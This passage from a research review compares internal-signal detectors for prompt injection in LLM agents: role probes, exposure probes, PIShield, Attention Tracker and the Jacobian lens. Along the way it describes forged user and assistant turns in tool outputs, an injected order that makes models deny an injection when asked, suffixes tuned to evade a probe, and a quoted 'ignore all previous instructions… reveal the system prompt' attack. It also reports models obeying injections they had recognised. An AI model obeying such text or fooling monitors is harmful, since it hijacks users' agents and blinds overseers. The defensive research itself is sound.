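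They did not transfer well, though. A direction learned from Slack left the attack success rate in the office environment at 30.5%, against a baseline of 31.2%, and the reverse transfer also had little effect. A direction learned from synthetic tool outputs hardly affected attacks through an agent's saved memory, while one learned from memory lowered their success from 62.4% to 18.5%. The role probe could still identify the source role across these channels. After the researchers removed the directions that identified the channel, its AUROC fell only from 0.972 to 0.958. A probe can therefore generalise to settings where an edit based on a similar contrast fails.

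Longer runs were harder to protect. Editing a single token at layer 24 instead of layer 20 raised the attack success rate from 38.6% to 84.1% in runs of three or more steps, but hardly changed it in runs of one step. Editing the whole tool output prevented most of this increase. When attackers adapted to a fixed direction on Llama, the edit gave no protection, and attacks succeeded 27.4% of the time with it and 26.3% without it.

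### Which role and which model

The evidence that the perceived speaker causes obedience is strongest for Userness in gpt-oss-20b. Random wrappers changed obedience while the command stayed fixed, and steering from tool to user changed it while all the text stayed fixed. Both experiments used essentially the same command. They make it likely that perceiving a command as the user's, or some part of what that involves, causes this model to obey. They do not establish that the probe's own direction is the cause, so there is little evidence that simply subtracting that direction would work as a defence.

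For CoTness, rewording the forgery changed its success in all six OpenAI models that Ye and colleagues tested, so style has a causal effect. It is unresolved whether style works by making the model mistake the forgery for its own reasoning, because Mogford's interventions could not isolate that step. Gupta and Tembey measured the Systemness of injections in two newer models but did not change it, so the evidence there is only correlational. For Qwen-2.5-7B, there is causal evidence that source role affects obedience in synthetic tasks, but no such evidence in AgentDojo.

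Ye suspects that heavy adversarial training teaches models to give less weight to role privileges in general, so other models may obey a perceived user less than gpt-oss-20b does.

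## Can a mismatch between true and perceived speaker reveal an attack?

A monitor can compare the perceived speaker with the true one, even if no one has settled whether the perceived speaker causes obedience. The software that serves the model assembles the input from separate messages, so the true role of every token is on record. If a probe shows that the model represents part of a tool output as user text, the model has misidentified the speaker. Ye and colleagues listed this idea among the open questions in their study, and Edelman and colleagues built a detector based on it in October 2026.

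The chat template shows who the true speaker is, so the probe's reading can be checked against it, and the probe can be trained without examples of attacks. Few other failures of language models can be checked this way. There is no such record for harmful intent, for example, so people building a monitor for it have to collect labelled examples of harmful requests.

### The rule

Let T be the tokens of one tool output, and **h**_t the hidden state at token t. The detector's score for that output is

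s(T) = max over t in T of [1 − P(tool | **h**_t)]

and it flags the output if s(T) > τ, where τ is a threshold set on clean data. The quantity in brackets is the token's non-tool probability. The token in the earlier worked example had a Toolness of 0.19, so its non-tool probability is 0.81. With τ at 0.8, that one token would flag the whole web page, even if every other token scored near zero.

The rule counts every role except tool, because attackers impersonate the assistant as well as the user. In the AgentDojo attacks that Edelman and colleagues built, the injected text imitates the model's reply to the tool result, then a new request from the user, then another tool call and its output. In their token-by-token plot of one test case, the scores were high on the parts that imitated the user and the assistant, and low on the parts that imitated a tool.

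To choose τ, an operator scores many ordinary tool outputs and picks the value that only a small share of them exceed. For a false-positive rate of 0.1% on 10,000 clean outputs, τ lies just below the tenth-highest score. The clean outputs have to resemble what the agent will read. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) tested detectors that classify text, and one of them flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30.1% of the harmless tool outputs in AgentDojo. An operator who sets a probe's threshold on ordinary prose could likewise underestimate its false-positive rate on tool outputs. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, tried setting the threshold so that 1% of normal traffic from the guarded application raised an alarm. Their probes learn from injections, but setting the threshold this way requires no attack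 examples and would suit a role probe too.

The rule works only if the probe reproduces the model's mistake about the speaker. A probe that always recovered the real tag would give injected text a high Toolness and never raise an alarm. This could happen because the real tag is in the input, and the hidden state might encode it in some directions while the model's behavior depends on a mistaken estimate in others. The tag and the estimate agree in clean training data, so training cannot make the probe read the estimate instead of the tag. Developers therefore still need attacks to test the detector, though not to train it.

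### Training on random tokens

Edelman and colleagues trained on whole conversations generated by a program, whereas the single-message recipe wraps one web passage in one tag. Each conversation begins with a system turn. A user turn is followed by an assistant reply or a tool call with equal probability, and every tool call is followed by a tool output. After any other turn, the next turn is the user's with probability 2/3 and the assistant's with probability 1/3. The median turn is 40 tokens long, and about 95% of turns are between 5 and 350 tokens.

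The program fills these turns with tokens drawn uniformly from the model's vocabulary, leaving out special tokens. The names of the tools and their arguments are also random. The text is meaningless, but the role tags around it correctly follow the model's own template.

As with the matched copies of web passages, the words give no clue to the role. But to classify a token in the sixth turn of a conversation, the probe has to separate the effect of the latest tag from those of the five earlier ones. This may be why changing the training data helped so much. Edelman and colleagues were surprised to find that random tokens gave the most effective probes.

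The probe predicts whether a token belongs to a tool message. Its input is the concatenated hidden states of all layers. The researchers took eight tokens of tool output and eight tokens from user or assistant messages in each of 86,650 conversations. This gave about 1.39 million training tokens, about as many as in Ye and colleagues' recipe but from far more documents. They trained 16 probes each for Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, drawing new random conversations and starting weights each time.

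### Results against other probes

The test data came from AgentDojo, the researchers' own simple tool-use tasks, and a public collection of agent conversations. The attacks on the simple tasks used seven kinds of injection, ranging from plain user-like text to complete forgeries of the chat format. The researchers ran the model eight times on each attack and dropped the attacks that never succeeded.

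| Source | Clean runs | Attacks | Kept for Gemma | Kept for Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 128 | 300 | 288 | 253 |
| Simple tool-use tasks | 1,516 | 6,762 | 3,621 | 6,490 |
| Public agent conversations | 512 | none | none | none |

On both models, the probes caught more than 99% of the remaining attacks at a threshold that produced no false alarms. This is an excellent result, but the number of clean runs limits how precisely very low false-positive rates can be estimated. With no alarms in 2,156 runs, the true rate could still be about 0.14%, and for AgentDojo alone, with 128 runs, it could be above 2%. The overall rate also weights each source equally, so a single false alarm in AgentDojo would raise it by 0.26 percentage points, if runs within a source count equally.

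"Detecting Prompt Injection Before Generation with Linear Probes of the Perceived Speaker" compares its detector with single-message role probes, which were tried in 128 configurations for Gemma and 136 for Qwen. The comparison uses the configuration that did best at false-positive rates below 1%, which should favor the role probes. That configuration still performed significantly worse than the probes trained on conversations.

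The role probes were also compared with probes trained directly to tell injected tool outputs from clean ones, using 400 conversations of each kind. One group of these injection probes was trained on injections that relied on content alone, and another was also trained on injections with fake special tokens. The role probes outperformed both groups at false positive rates between 0% and 1%, even though the second group had trained on attacks much like those in the test. However, the injection probes had only 12,800 training tokens, 16 from each of 800 conversations, which is less than 1% of what the role probes had. The extra data is an advantage of the method, since random conversations are easy to produce and realistic attacks are laborious. But the comparison doesn't show whether a role probe would outperform an injection probe trained on a very large collection of attacks.

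Gupta and Tembey obtained much weaker results when they used a single-message role probe as a detector. Its AUROC was 0.707 on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 0.770 on Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it, rising to 0.822 and 0.802 when they counted only successful attacks. However, their experiment doesn't test the mismatch rule, because they measured Systemness and placed the outside content inside the user's message, where text that sounds like a user matches its tag. Some of their attacks also simply order the model to ignore its instructions, without pretending to come from another speaker.

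### Asking the model who wrote the text

Before training probes, Edelman and colleagues tried a simpler way to identify the perceived speaker. They added a user turn that quoted part of an earlier message and asked, "Did I send this to you?" If the model attributes part of a tool output to the user, this method flags the output. They later compared it with the role probe on 1,000 conversations per condition, having already set the probe's threshold to give a false-positive rate of 0.1% on the data from the previous test. The table shows the share of tool outputs that each method flagged.

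| Condition | Gemma, asked | Gemma, probe | Qwen, asked | Qwen, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Injected | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Injected, with an order to deny it | 0% | 100% | 25% | 100% |

Both methods were perfect in every condition before the last. In that condition, the injected text began by telling the model to say that a message had come from a tool if anyone asked. Gemma then denied every injection, and Qwen denied three-quarters of them.

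Injections are meant to control the model's behaviour, including its answers, so an attacker who can hijack the agent can often also hijack a monitor that relies on those answers. The probe instead reads the hidden states at the injected tokens, and an order about how to answer later questions doesn't necessarily change how the model represents the speaker of those tokens. To evade the probe, an attacker would have to find wording that the model represents as tool output but still obeys. The denial order targeted only the question, so the 100% in the last row doesn't show how well the probe would work against an attacker who searched for such wording.

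A thousand conversations also leave some uncertainty. The 95% intervals run from 99.6% to 100% for the injected outputs and from 0% to 0.4% for the clean ones. At the upper limit of 0.4%, an agent service that processed a million clean tool outputs a day would get 4,000 false alarms.

Asking also takes a lot of computation, because the model has to process the question and the quoted passage for every check. A probe adds very little. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) estimates that a linear probe on all layers of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion per token.

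### Long inputs

The detector takes the highest score of any token, so a longer tool output has more chances to cause a false alarm. If each harmless token has a probability q of exceeding the threshold, and the tokens are independent, the probability of a false alarm on an output of n tokens is

1 − (1 − q)^n

Suppose q is 1 in 100,000:

| Length of the output | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|
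| 100 tokens | 0.1% |
| 1,000 tokens | 1.0% |
| 5,000 tokens | 4.9% |
| 50,000 tokens | 39% |

To keep the false-alarm rate at 0.1% for outputs of 5,000 tokens, q would have to be about 1 in 5 million. An agent may also read many outputs in one task. If q were about 1 in 100,000, twenty pages of 5,000 tokens each would give a 63% chance of at least one false alarm.

Neighbouring tokens share context and often score high together, so their scores are not independent. If false alarms came in runs of ten tokens, there would be a tenth as many runs, and the chance of a false alarm on a 5,000-token page would fall to about 0.5%. The formula probably overstates the problem, but a threshold chosen on short outputs will still be too low for long ones. Operators can avoid this by setting the threshold on outputs as long as those the agent normally reads, or by using a different threshold for each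 range of lengths.

Taking the average score instead would remove the effect of length on false alarms, but it would let an attacker hide a command in a long page. Kramár and colleagues measured both problems in their probes for cyberattack requests. They chose thresholds on short prompts and tested the probes on long ones. The long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. A linear probe that averaged over all tokens flagged only 0.5% of them, but it missed 99% of the long attacks. A probe that took the maximum in each of 20 components and added the results missed no attacks but flagged 82% of the harmless prompts. This was the worst of several designs based on maxima, and another flagged about 8%. The probe they selected averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average. It flagged 1.2% of the harmless prompts and missed 3% of the attacks.

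He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, went a step further and required several windows to agree. Their probes look for requests about chemical and biological weapons, and earlier versions raised false alarms when a harmless conversation contained a few sensitive terms. If z_t is the probe's raw score at token t, before the sigmoid, the method first averages it over the latest 16 tokens:

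z̄_t = (z_t + z_{t−1} + … + z_{t−15}) / 16

The method then averages the eight highest values of z̄_t. Because the windows overlap, eight can fit into 23 consecutive tokens, so a command of one or two sentences could still raise the score. The new training objective also penalised isolated peaks in harmless conversations. At a false-positive rate of 1%, recall was about 36% higher, in relative terms, than with strong earlier methods.

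Averaging over windows of tokens would probably help a role probe as well. Suppose one stray token in a harmless page has a non-tool probability of 0.99 and its neighbours have 0.05, while every token of a 20-token injected command has 0.8. Scoring by the maximum ranks the harmless page above the attack. With an average over 16 tokens, the harmless page scores 0.11 and the command 0.8. Averaging makes very short commands harder to detect, since six tokens at 0.8 among ten at 0.05 average only 0.33. An attacker could also try to lower the average by mixing words that resemble tool output into the command. Edelman and colleagues used the maximum because it was the obvious choice and they did not want to tune the rule to their test. They report no results for windows.

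### Attacks that the rule misses

The mismatch rule detects only attacks that impersonate another role. It misses a malicious email that the agent obeys because the user told it to follow any instructions in the email.

Impersonation is still a serious threat. In Edelman and colleagues' tests on office tasks from AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 carried out the attacker's task 49.8% of the time when a real user requested it and 47.8% of the time when a forged user message did. The corresponding rates were 28.6% and 29.7% for Claude Opus 5, and 34.8% and 22.0% for Claude Opus 4.8. A forged message therefore had about as much influence as a real user on the first two models and about 63% as much on the third. The attackers could insert any ordinary text into the tool output, which is more freedom than AgentDojo normally allows. With AgentDojo's usual formatting, the attack still worked on GPT-5.4 but not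 on Claude Opus 5.

The recall of above 99% also applies only to attacks that worked at least once in eight runs. An attack that succeeds with probability p passes this filter with probability 1 − (1 − p)^8, which is 99.6% for an attack that works half the time, 57% for one that works a tenth of the time, and 15% for one that works once in fifty attempts. The test set therefore contains mostly strong attacks. For Gemma, the filter removed nearly half of the attacks on the simple tasks, mainly because it resisted many of the attacks that relied on content alone.

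Edelman and colleagues argue that if an attack never fools the model, a detector can safely either flag it or ignore it. This is reasonable, but an attack that fails eight times may still work occasionally. If it works one time in fifty, someone who sends it in a thousand emails will hijack about twenty agents. The recall figure also can't be compared with that of a detector tested on every injection, including those the model ignores.

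### Quoted conversations

A tool output can contain user-like text without any attack. A customer-support agent may open the transcript of an earlier chat, and a programming agent may read another assistant's logs. User messages keep most of their Userness inside tool tags, so a mismatch detector could flag many such transcripts. Raising the threshold enough to let these transcripts through would also let through injections with similar scores.

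The clean data in Edelman and colleagues' test included emails, so a message from one person to another doesn't necessarily raise an alarm. A saved chat between a user and an assistant is a harder case, because it resembles the conversation the model is having. Kale and Vishwanath found that harmless look-alikes set off most probes trained on injections. An equivalent test for a role probe would use saved chats without injections.

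An alarm on a transcript could correctly identify role confusion even when there is no attacker. The model may really represent the quoted customer as its own user, and it might then answer the customer's old question instead of summarising the chat. The source-role probes of Yu and colleagues, which classify whether the model should carry out a passage or treat it as data, might help to distinguish this confusion from an attack, but the researchers did not test them on saved chats.

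## How do role probes compare with other internal signals?

A role probe uses one of several internal signals available during prefill. Other detectors read a hidden state at the end of the input, track the model's attention, or translate its internal state into words. The detectors are also trained on different labels, so two of them can disagree about the same email and each still be right about the property it measures.

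### Exposure probes

An exposure probe estimates whether the model has just read an injection. For *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues ran agents through AgentDojo and labelled each point where the assistant was about to respond. The label was positive if the latest tool result contained injected text, regardless of what the agent did next. In the email example, the label is positive after the assistant opens Bob's message. If the assistant then checks the calendar and gets clean data, the next label is negative, even though Bob's instruction is still in the context.

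The runs covered 92 usable combinations of four environments, four system prompts and six attack templates. Eight of these combinations supplied the training data. The strictest test used 16 combinations whose environment, system prompt and attack were all absent from training. On that test, the best probe for each of eight models had an AUROC between 0.934 and 0.979, while random directions averaged 0.46 to 0.59. The probe figures are slightly optimistic, because Dong and colleagues chose each model's best layer by its score on the same test. Model size made little difference. Qwen3.5-2B, with 2 billion parameters, reached 0.979, and Kimi-K3, with 2.8 trillion, reached 0.977.

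The probes needed little training data. Training on one combination instead of eight lowered the AUROC for GLM-5.2 only from 0.949 to 0.944, and a Qwen3-8B probe trained on 256 examples reached 0.909. The full Qwen3-8B probe also scored 0.965 on two other agent benchmarks, and a probe trained on English runs scored 0.940 on a Chinese version of AgentDojo.

When Qwen3-8B processed other models' transcripts, its probe performed about as well as each model's own probe. A company whose agent runs on a closed model could therefore run a small open model alongside it as a detector. A role probe is harder to use this way because the perceived speaker, unlike the presence of an injection, depends on which model processes the text. The small model might attribute Bob's order to a tool while the agent attributes it to the user.

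To find out what the probes respond to, the researchers tested 128 candidate explanations, such as "a tool result appears to contain malicious instructions". They inserted a two-option question about each one at the start of the model's reasoning and read the probabilities of the two answers. They then scored the explanation as

B = √(αγ), with γ = max(0, 2(G − 0.5))

where α is the size of the rank correlation between the model's belief in the explanation and the probe's reading, and G is the AUROC with which that belief alone predicts exposure. For Qwen3-8B, the best explanation was that a tool output contains a directive about how the model should respond. Its G was 0.947 and its B was 0.613, which implies a rank correlation of about 0.42. The plain statement that prompt-injection risk is present never came first, and it ranked 87th for Gemma-4-31B. In some models, then, the exposure signal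 may be close to what a role probe measures, since a directive in tool output is text that sounds like a user's. These are correlations, and the best explanation varied between models.

### Registering an injection and acting on it anyway

A model can carry a clear signal that it has encountered an injection and still be vulnerable to the attack. In runs where the agent encountered an injection, attacks succeeded 24.1% of the time against Qwen3-8B and 0.4% of the time against GLM-5.2. Yet the exposure probe had a slightly higher AUROC on Qwen3-8B (0.976) than on GLM-5.2 (0.949).

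Dong and colleagues examined 634 turns in which Qwen3-8B had just read an injection and the probe had detected it. GPT-5.4 judged the model's reasoning and tool call in each turn. In 47.0% of the turns, the model recognised the risk in its reasoning but did not respond defensively. In another 30.9%, it never considered the risk in its reasoning. It identified the danger and acted safely in the remaining 22.1%. The attack eventually failed after 92.9% of those safe turns, but the reported precision and recall imply that it failed after only about 43% of all 634 turns. Qwen3-8B was the most vulnerable of the eight models, and the turns came from some of the hardest settings, so the share of safe turns would probably be higher for other models and in easier settings.

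The researchers call this a gap between knowledge and action. They found the exposure signal in models that had only been pretrained, with AUROCs of 0.964 and 0.945, and suggest that later training does not reliably connect it to behaviour. "Knowledge" may be too strong a word for the probe results, because injected text usually differs in wording from the data around it, and a model could encode that difference without treating it as a warning. The judged turns are better evidence of knowledge, because in nearly half of them the model stated the risk in its reasoning. Dong and colleagues also used the probe to trigger a short passage of defensive reasoning, which made attacks much less successful.

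Obedience was harder to predict than exposure. On Qwen3-8B, probes trained on the final outcome of the attack had AUROCs of 0.825 to 0.891, compared with 0.959 to 0.976 for exposure. Some of this difference must be due to chance, since Jia and colleagues found that a reasoning agent's response is often not yet determined when the agent reads the injection.

### A probe for instructions in data

Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025) base *PIShield* on the observation that an injection is an instruction, whereas ordinary retrieved data usually is not. They give a model only the outside data, without the user's request, and apply a linear probe to the hidden state at the last token. They trained the probe on 10,000 clean passages and 10,000 passages with inserted instructions. The model that reads the data can differ from the one that runs the agent, and is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by default.

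On its own benchmarks of documents and single-turn tasks, PIShield raised false alarms on 0.5% of clean inputs and missed 1.4% of attacks. Because of its premise, its main weakness is harmless text that contains instructions, such as a manual or a to-do list. A role probe should not flag a manual that sounds nothing like a user, but it may flag a saved chat.

Zou and colleagues found no layer that worked in the version of Llama-3.1-8B without instruction tuning, and concluded that this tuning is critical. Dong and colleagues' results on pretrained models suggest otherwise. The two studies used different models, text and reading positions, so they may disagree because their probes learned different features of an injection.

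### Attention leaving the user's instruction

Each layer of a model has several attention heads, and each head distributes a total weight of 1 over the tokens read so far. In *Attention Tracker*, Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024) measured the weight that the last input token gives to the user's instruction. They found that this weight dropped in certain heads when the data contained an injection, and they called this the distraction effect. Attack templates with higher success rates caused a larger drop.

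If A(I) is a head's weight on the instruction and A(D) its weight on the data, the detector's code computes

focus = A(I) / [A(I) + A(D)]

and averages it over a few selected heads. Suppose a head gives 0.30 to the request to read the latest email and 0.10 to a harmless email. Its focus is 0.75. If Bob's order changes the weights to 0.08 and 0.32, the focus falls to 0.20. The detector raises an alarm when the average is below a threshold.

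To select the heads, Hung and colleagues used 30 random sentences, and the same sentences with an order to ignore the previous instruction and say some word. They kept a head if

μ_clean − 4σ_clean > μ_attack + 4σ_attack

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the head's score. A head with means of 0.80 and 0.40 and standard deviations of 0.03 and 0.05 passes, because 0.68 is greater than 0.60. In Llama-3-8B, about 0.3% of heads passed, and they gave an AUROC of 0.986 on one collection of attacks, against 0.821 for all heads together. Across five models and two collections of single-turn attacks, AUROCs ranged from 0.97 to 1.00.

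Hung and colleagues reported that the length of the data hardly affected Attention Tracker's score, but in later tests the method performed badly on long inputs. In Zou and colleagues' comparison, it flagged none of the harmless short texts and 98% to 99% of the harmless long documents. Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, found that its average AUROC on AgentDojo was only 0.57. They used just 51 AgentDojo samples and models from 2024 or earlier, and HiddenLayer, a security vendor, sponsored their work.

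Kawasaki and Lee also found a reason for the failure. In Qwen2-1.5B, about 42% of heads gave the user's instruction a larger share of attention when an AgentDojo attack was present, and the selection rule discards them because it selects only heads whose share drops. A classifier trained on AgentDojo that could give each head a positive or negative weight reached an average AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.62 for Attention Tracker with the same training data. Storing attention weights also takes more memory than storing hidden states. For an input of 2,048 tokens, it raised peak use from 1.7 to 9.6 gigabytes, compared with 2.2 for hidden states. Code that kept only the last token's weights could avoid much of this increase.

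### Activation change and concept readouts

TaskTracker, the method in *Get my drift?* (2024), measures how much the outside data changes the model's internal state. It takes one reading after the model has processed the user's task alone and another after it has processed the task and the data:

Δ = **h**(task and data) − **h**(task)

A classifier then learns to distinguish changes caused by clean data from changes caused by injected data. The idea is that a harmless email adds facts without changing the task, while Bob's order introduces a new task. Zou and colleagues point out that the injected task may be close to the original task, as when a document tells the model to answer the user's own question incorrectly. In their tests, TaskTracker missed 3% of attacks in its own benchmark and an average of 32% across all the benchmarks. It also flagged most of the harmless long documents.

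The Jacobian lens is a general tool for reading hidden states as words. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* in July 2026. For each layer ℓ, the method estimates

J_ℓ = average of ∂**h**_final,t′ / ∂**h**_ℓ,t

over many prompts, positions t and positions t′ at or after t. The derivative gives the effect of a small change in an intermediate hidden state on the final-layer states, from which the model chooses its words. Multiplying a hidden state by J_ℓ and applying the model's usual output step therefore produces a ranking of words that the state makes the model more likely to say. In one example, the lens showed that Claude Opus 4.5 had internally identified suspicious search results as a prompt injection, although its answer never mentioned it.

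Gupta and Tembey built a detector by training a classifier on how highly the lens ranked words such as "injection", "fake" and "fraud". Some of these rankings came from the first 20 tokens of the reply, so this version could not block an input before generation.

### The same attacks for five signals

Gupta and Tembey tested five detectors on the same prompts: the Jacobian lens, PIShield, Attention Tracker, a role probe and an exposure probe. They used 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless controls for each of two models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it. Every prompt was a user message with one field for the task and another for outside content. GPT-5.6-luna judged from each reply whether the model had materially done what the attacker wanted. Attacks succeeded 800 times on Qwen and 569 times on Gemma. The table gives AUROCs for successful and failed attacks, each measured against the same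 controls.

| Signal | Qwen, successful | Qwen, failed | Gemma, successful | Gemma, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role probe | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Jacobian lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

Attention Tracker, the exposure probe and the role probe separated successful attacks from harmless prompts better than they separated failed attacks from harmless prompts. The Jacobian lens and PIShield separated failed attacks better on both models.

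The attacks themselves may explain why. One that failed on Qwen was an order at the end of some meeting notes to ignore all previous instructions, enter an "unrestricted expert mode" and reveal the system prompt. One that succeeded was an internal note in a support ticket about travel expenses that asked for administrator addresses and account-naming rules. The first is easy to recognise and refuse, while the second looks like part of the document, so a probe trained to separate injected from clean prompts will tend to give the first a higher score.

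The pattern has two possible explanations. Crude wording may both raise the probe's score and make the model refuse, with no direct link between the two, or the recognition that the probe measures may itself help the model refuse. Gupta and Tembey lean towards the second explanation, but their successful and failed attacks are different texts, so the results fit both. A better way to test this would be to run the same prompt many times and compare the runs, or to change the recognition signal directly.

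To obey an injected order, the model has to use information from the outside content when it writes its reply. Attention Tracker measures the flow of that information at the last input token, which may be why it ranked successful attacks so well. The exposure probe's training labels also record only whether an injection is present, so it is an exception to the idea that presence probes favour failed attacks. It was trained on AgentDojo, where several attack templates are written as messages from the user, so it may have become sensitive to text that claims the user's authority.

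The mix of successful and failed attacks affects any overall score. On Gemma, PIShield had the best AUROC over all attacks, 0.935, because 72% of them failed. If 90% had succeeded and each detector's separate AUROCs for successful and failed attacks had stayed the same, PIShield would have scored about 0.84 and Attention Tracker 0.86. The researchers also changed the mix by replacing some failed attacks with strengthened versions that worked. Most of these ended with an added sentence telling the model to treat the embedded instruction as the controlling request. The strengthened versions made up 7% of the successful attacks on Qwen and 41% on Gemma. The added sentence might draw attention by itself, which makes the Gemma result harder to interpret, but it cannot explain much of the 0.949 on Qwen.

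The comparison is a weak test of role probes because Gupta and Tembey measured Systemness in user messages, not Userness in tool outputs. Systemness also depends heavily on position, so it is poorly suited to content in the middle of a prompt. The other detectors were also adapted. PIShield, for example, received the task and the data together. Gupta and Tembey both work for Operant AI, a security vendor.

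They also cite BASIS, a concurrent 2026 study by Qin and colleagues that supports the distinction between presence and obedience. Its probe for the existence of an injection had a perfect AUROC on six models, but it predicted which attacks would succeed with an AUROC of only 0.707. A probe trained on success averaged 0.953.

### Where compliance becomes visible

Wen and colleagues looked for the point in the network at which a model commits to obeying an attack. They gave five models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, the role of a customer service agent that should discuss only its company's products. They then sent 300 queries, some of them attacks, and patched one layer at a time, replacing its state with the average from runs in which the model had resisted.

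In Qwen3-4B, the patch made the model resist in 15.5% of cases at layer 16, compared with about 90% at layer 24. In all five models, the effect peaked between 63% and 91% of the way through the network. Eight well-chosen dimensions of the 2,560 in Qwen3-4B's hidden state were enough to produce resistance in 81% of cases. Replacing only the output of layer 24's attention stage, or only that of its MLP, had an effect in 21.4% of cases, so most of the relevant information came from earlier layers.

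This seems to conflict with the steering experiment on gpt-oss-20b, in which an edit at layer 11, near the middle of the network, controlled whether the agent obeyed. But that experiment edited the model's internal state at the injected command, while Wen and colleagues edited it at the last token of the input. Information about the command can reach the last token only through attention, so replacing that token's state before the information arrives would remove little. If that explanation is right, a role probe measures how the model represents the command before the transfer, Attention Tracker measures the transfer, and a late-layer probe at the last token measures the result.

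Wen and colleagues also used hidden states for detection. They compared attacks with 100 harmless queries written with the vocabulary of injections. A linear classifier at layer 24 had an AUROC of 0.993, compared with 0.888 at layer 1 and 0.892 at layer 36. When attackers replaced letters with similar-looking digits, the layer 1 classifier caught 13.3% of the attacks and the layer 24 classifier caught all of them. ProtectAI's text classifier, a separate model whose only input is the text, had an AUROC of 0.709 on the same queries.

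The researchers also optimised a suffix to evade the layer 24 classifier while the model still complied. The suffix cut that classifier's recall from 100% to 48% at a false-positive rate of 5%, but only lowered the text classifier's from 62.5% to 60%. The text classifier was less accurate overall, but the two missed different attacks, so it could still catch some that evade the layer 24 classifier.

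Wen and colleagues found that layer 24 was best for both detection and intervention, and they take this as evidence that it holds the decision to comply. But their classifier was trained to separate attacks from harmless queries, without information about which attacks succeeded. Dong and colleagues' best layers also ranged widely, from layer 2 of 32 in Qwen3.5-9B to late layers in other models. The layer that works well for detecting an attack is therefore not necessarily the one that holds the decision to comply.

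The localisation is also much weaker outside the original setting. On two public collections of varied attacks, patching worked at most 12% of the time with averages from those collections, and 19% with averages from the customer service setting. With reasoning turned on, patching success peaked at 21% in Qwen3-4B and at 6%, barely above the random control, in a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. In agent tests with Mistral-7B, a probe identified injected tool results perfectly, but probes for compliance had AUROCs of only 0.72 on InjecAgent and 0.54 on AgentDojo. In these tests, patching single tokens did no better than random vectors. An agent's decision may form over several generated steps, which would limit any detector that takes one reading at prefill.

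### Matching the signal to the aim

A security team that wants to count attempted injections or find the websites that carry them needs a signal that detects attacks even when the agent ignores them. For agents that use tools over several steps, exposure probes have the best evidence of doing this. PIShield fits an earlier stage, such as screening documents before they reach the agent, if few of those documents contain legitimate instructions.

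An operator who wants to stop an agent only when an attacker has gained control needs a signal that tracks whether the injected text is influencing the agent. Attention Tracker was the best of the five for this on short, clearly divided prompts. It did poorly on AgentDojo even after retraining, so an operator whose agent reads long tool outputs would have to replace its head selection and averaging with a classifier trained on such outputs. The operator could also train a probe directly on attack success, but scores for such probes vary too much between studies to assume that one will work on a new task.

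Role probes are most useful when the threat is text in a tool output that impersonates the user or the assistant. They don't need to be trained on examples of attacks, and they score every token, so investigators can trace an alarm to the passage that caused it, whereas the exposure probe and the focus score each give one number for the whole input. A role probe can miss an instruction that impersonates nobody, which is a reason to run an exposure probe as well. Both can use the same prefill. The Jacobian lens is better suited to investigating how the model interpreted a suspicious page, because its output is a list of readable words.

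## Do high detection scores hold up under stricter tests?

Exposure probes had AUROCs above 0.93 on attacks, environments and system prompts absent from their training data. To examine how much of such a score depends on detecting the injection itself, Kale and Vishwanath ran six open models through AgentDojo and trained probes with the method from *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*.

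In that method, the positive examples are moments when the agent has just read injected text. The negative examples are the other moments in the same attacked runs, before the injection arrives or after the agent has moved on to ordinary data. The two groups therefore also differ in when they occur and in how much text the agent has just read.

### Seven numbers instead of hidden states

Kale and Vishwanath fitted a logistic regression to seven statistics of the conversation. Four describe position: the step number, the number of messages, the number of tool outputs so far, and whether the latest message is a tool output. The other three are the lengths of the prompt, the latest tool output, and all tool outputs combined. The classifier had no access to the words or to the model's hidden states.

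A baseline that used only position and length had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 in applications that appeared in training and 0.91 to 0.96 in new ones. The probes scored 0.97 to 1.00. Position alone gave 0.80 to 0.86, and length accounted for the rest of the baseline's score because an injection usually makes a tool output longer.

These patterns come from the benchmark, which plants injections at predictable points. They are much the same in every environment, so testing on a new one does not expose them. Researchers call such a pattern a shortcut, meaning a feature that separates the training labels but isn't what the monitor is meant to detect. A real attacker can put a short injection in any email, so a monitor that relies on position or length may miss it.

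### Clean twins, look-alikes and harmless instructions

For a stricter test, Kale and Vishwanath compared each attack with cases from the same moment of the same task. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill saved in a file. In the attack, the file also contains a formatted block that claims to be an important message from the user, tells the agent to send money to the attacker's account first, and ends with the user's signature. The other cases change only this block:

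- The *clean twin* is the same bill without the block.
- The *harmless look-alike* keeps the block, the greeting and the signature, but the message is that the quarterly planning review has moved to Friday at 2 pm.
- The *harmless instruction* is a plain sentence for a human reader, such as "Please bring your laptop to Thursday's workshop."
- The *plain-text attack* is the attacker's request without the formatting, and a detector should flag it.

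The table gives the median share of each that the probes flagged at the default threshold of 0.5. The "matched" probes had additional training data, described below.

| Applications | Probe | Clean twins | Look-alikes | Harmless instructions | Plain-text attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | Standard | 80% | 98% | 90% | 98% |
| Seen in training | Matched | 17% | 11% | 33% | 96% |
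| New | Standard | 70% | 94% | 82% | 95% |
| New | Matched | 6% | 10% | 15% | 58% |

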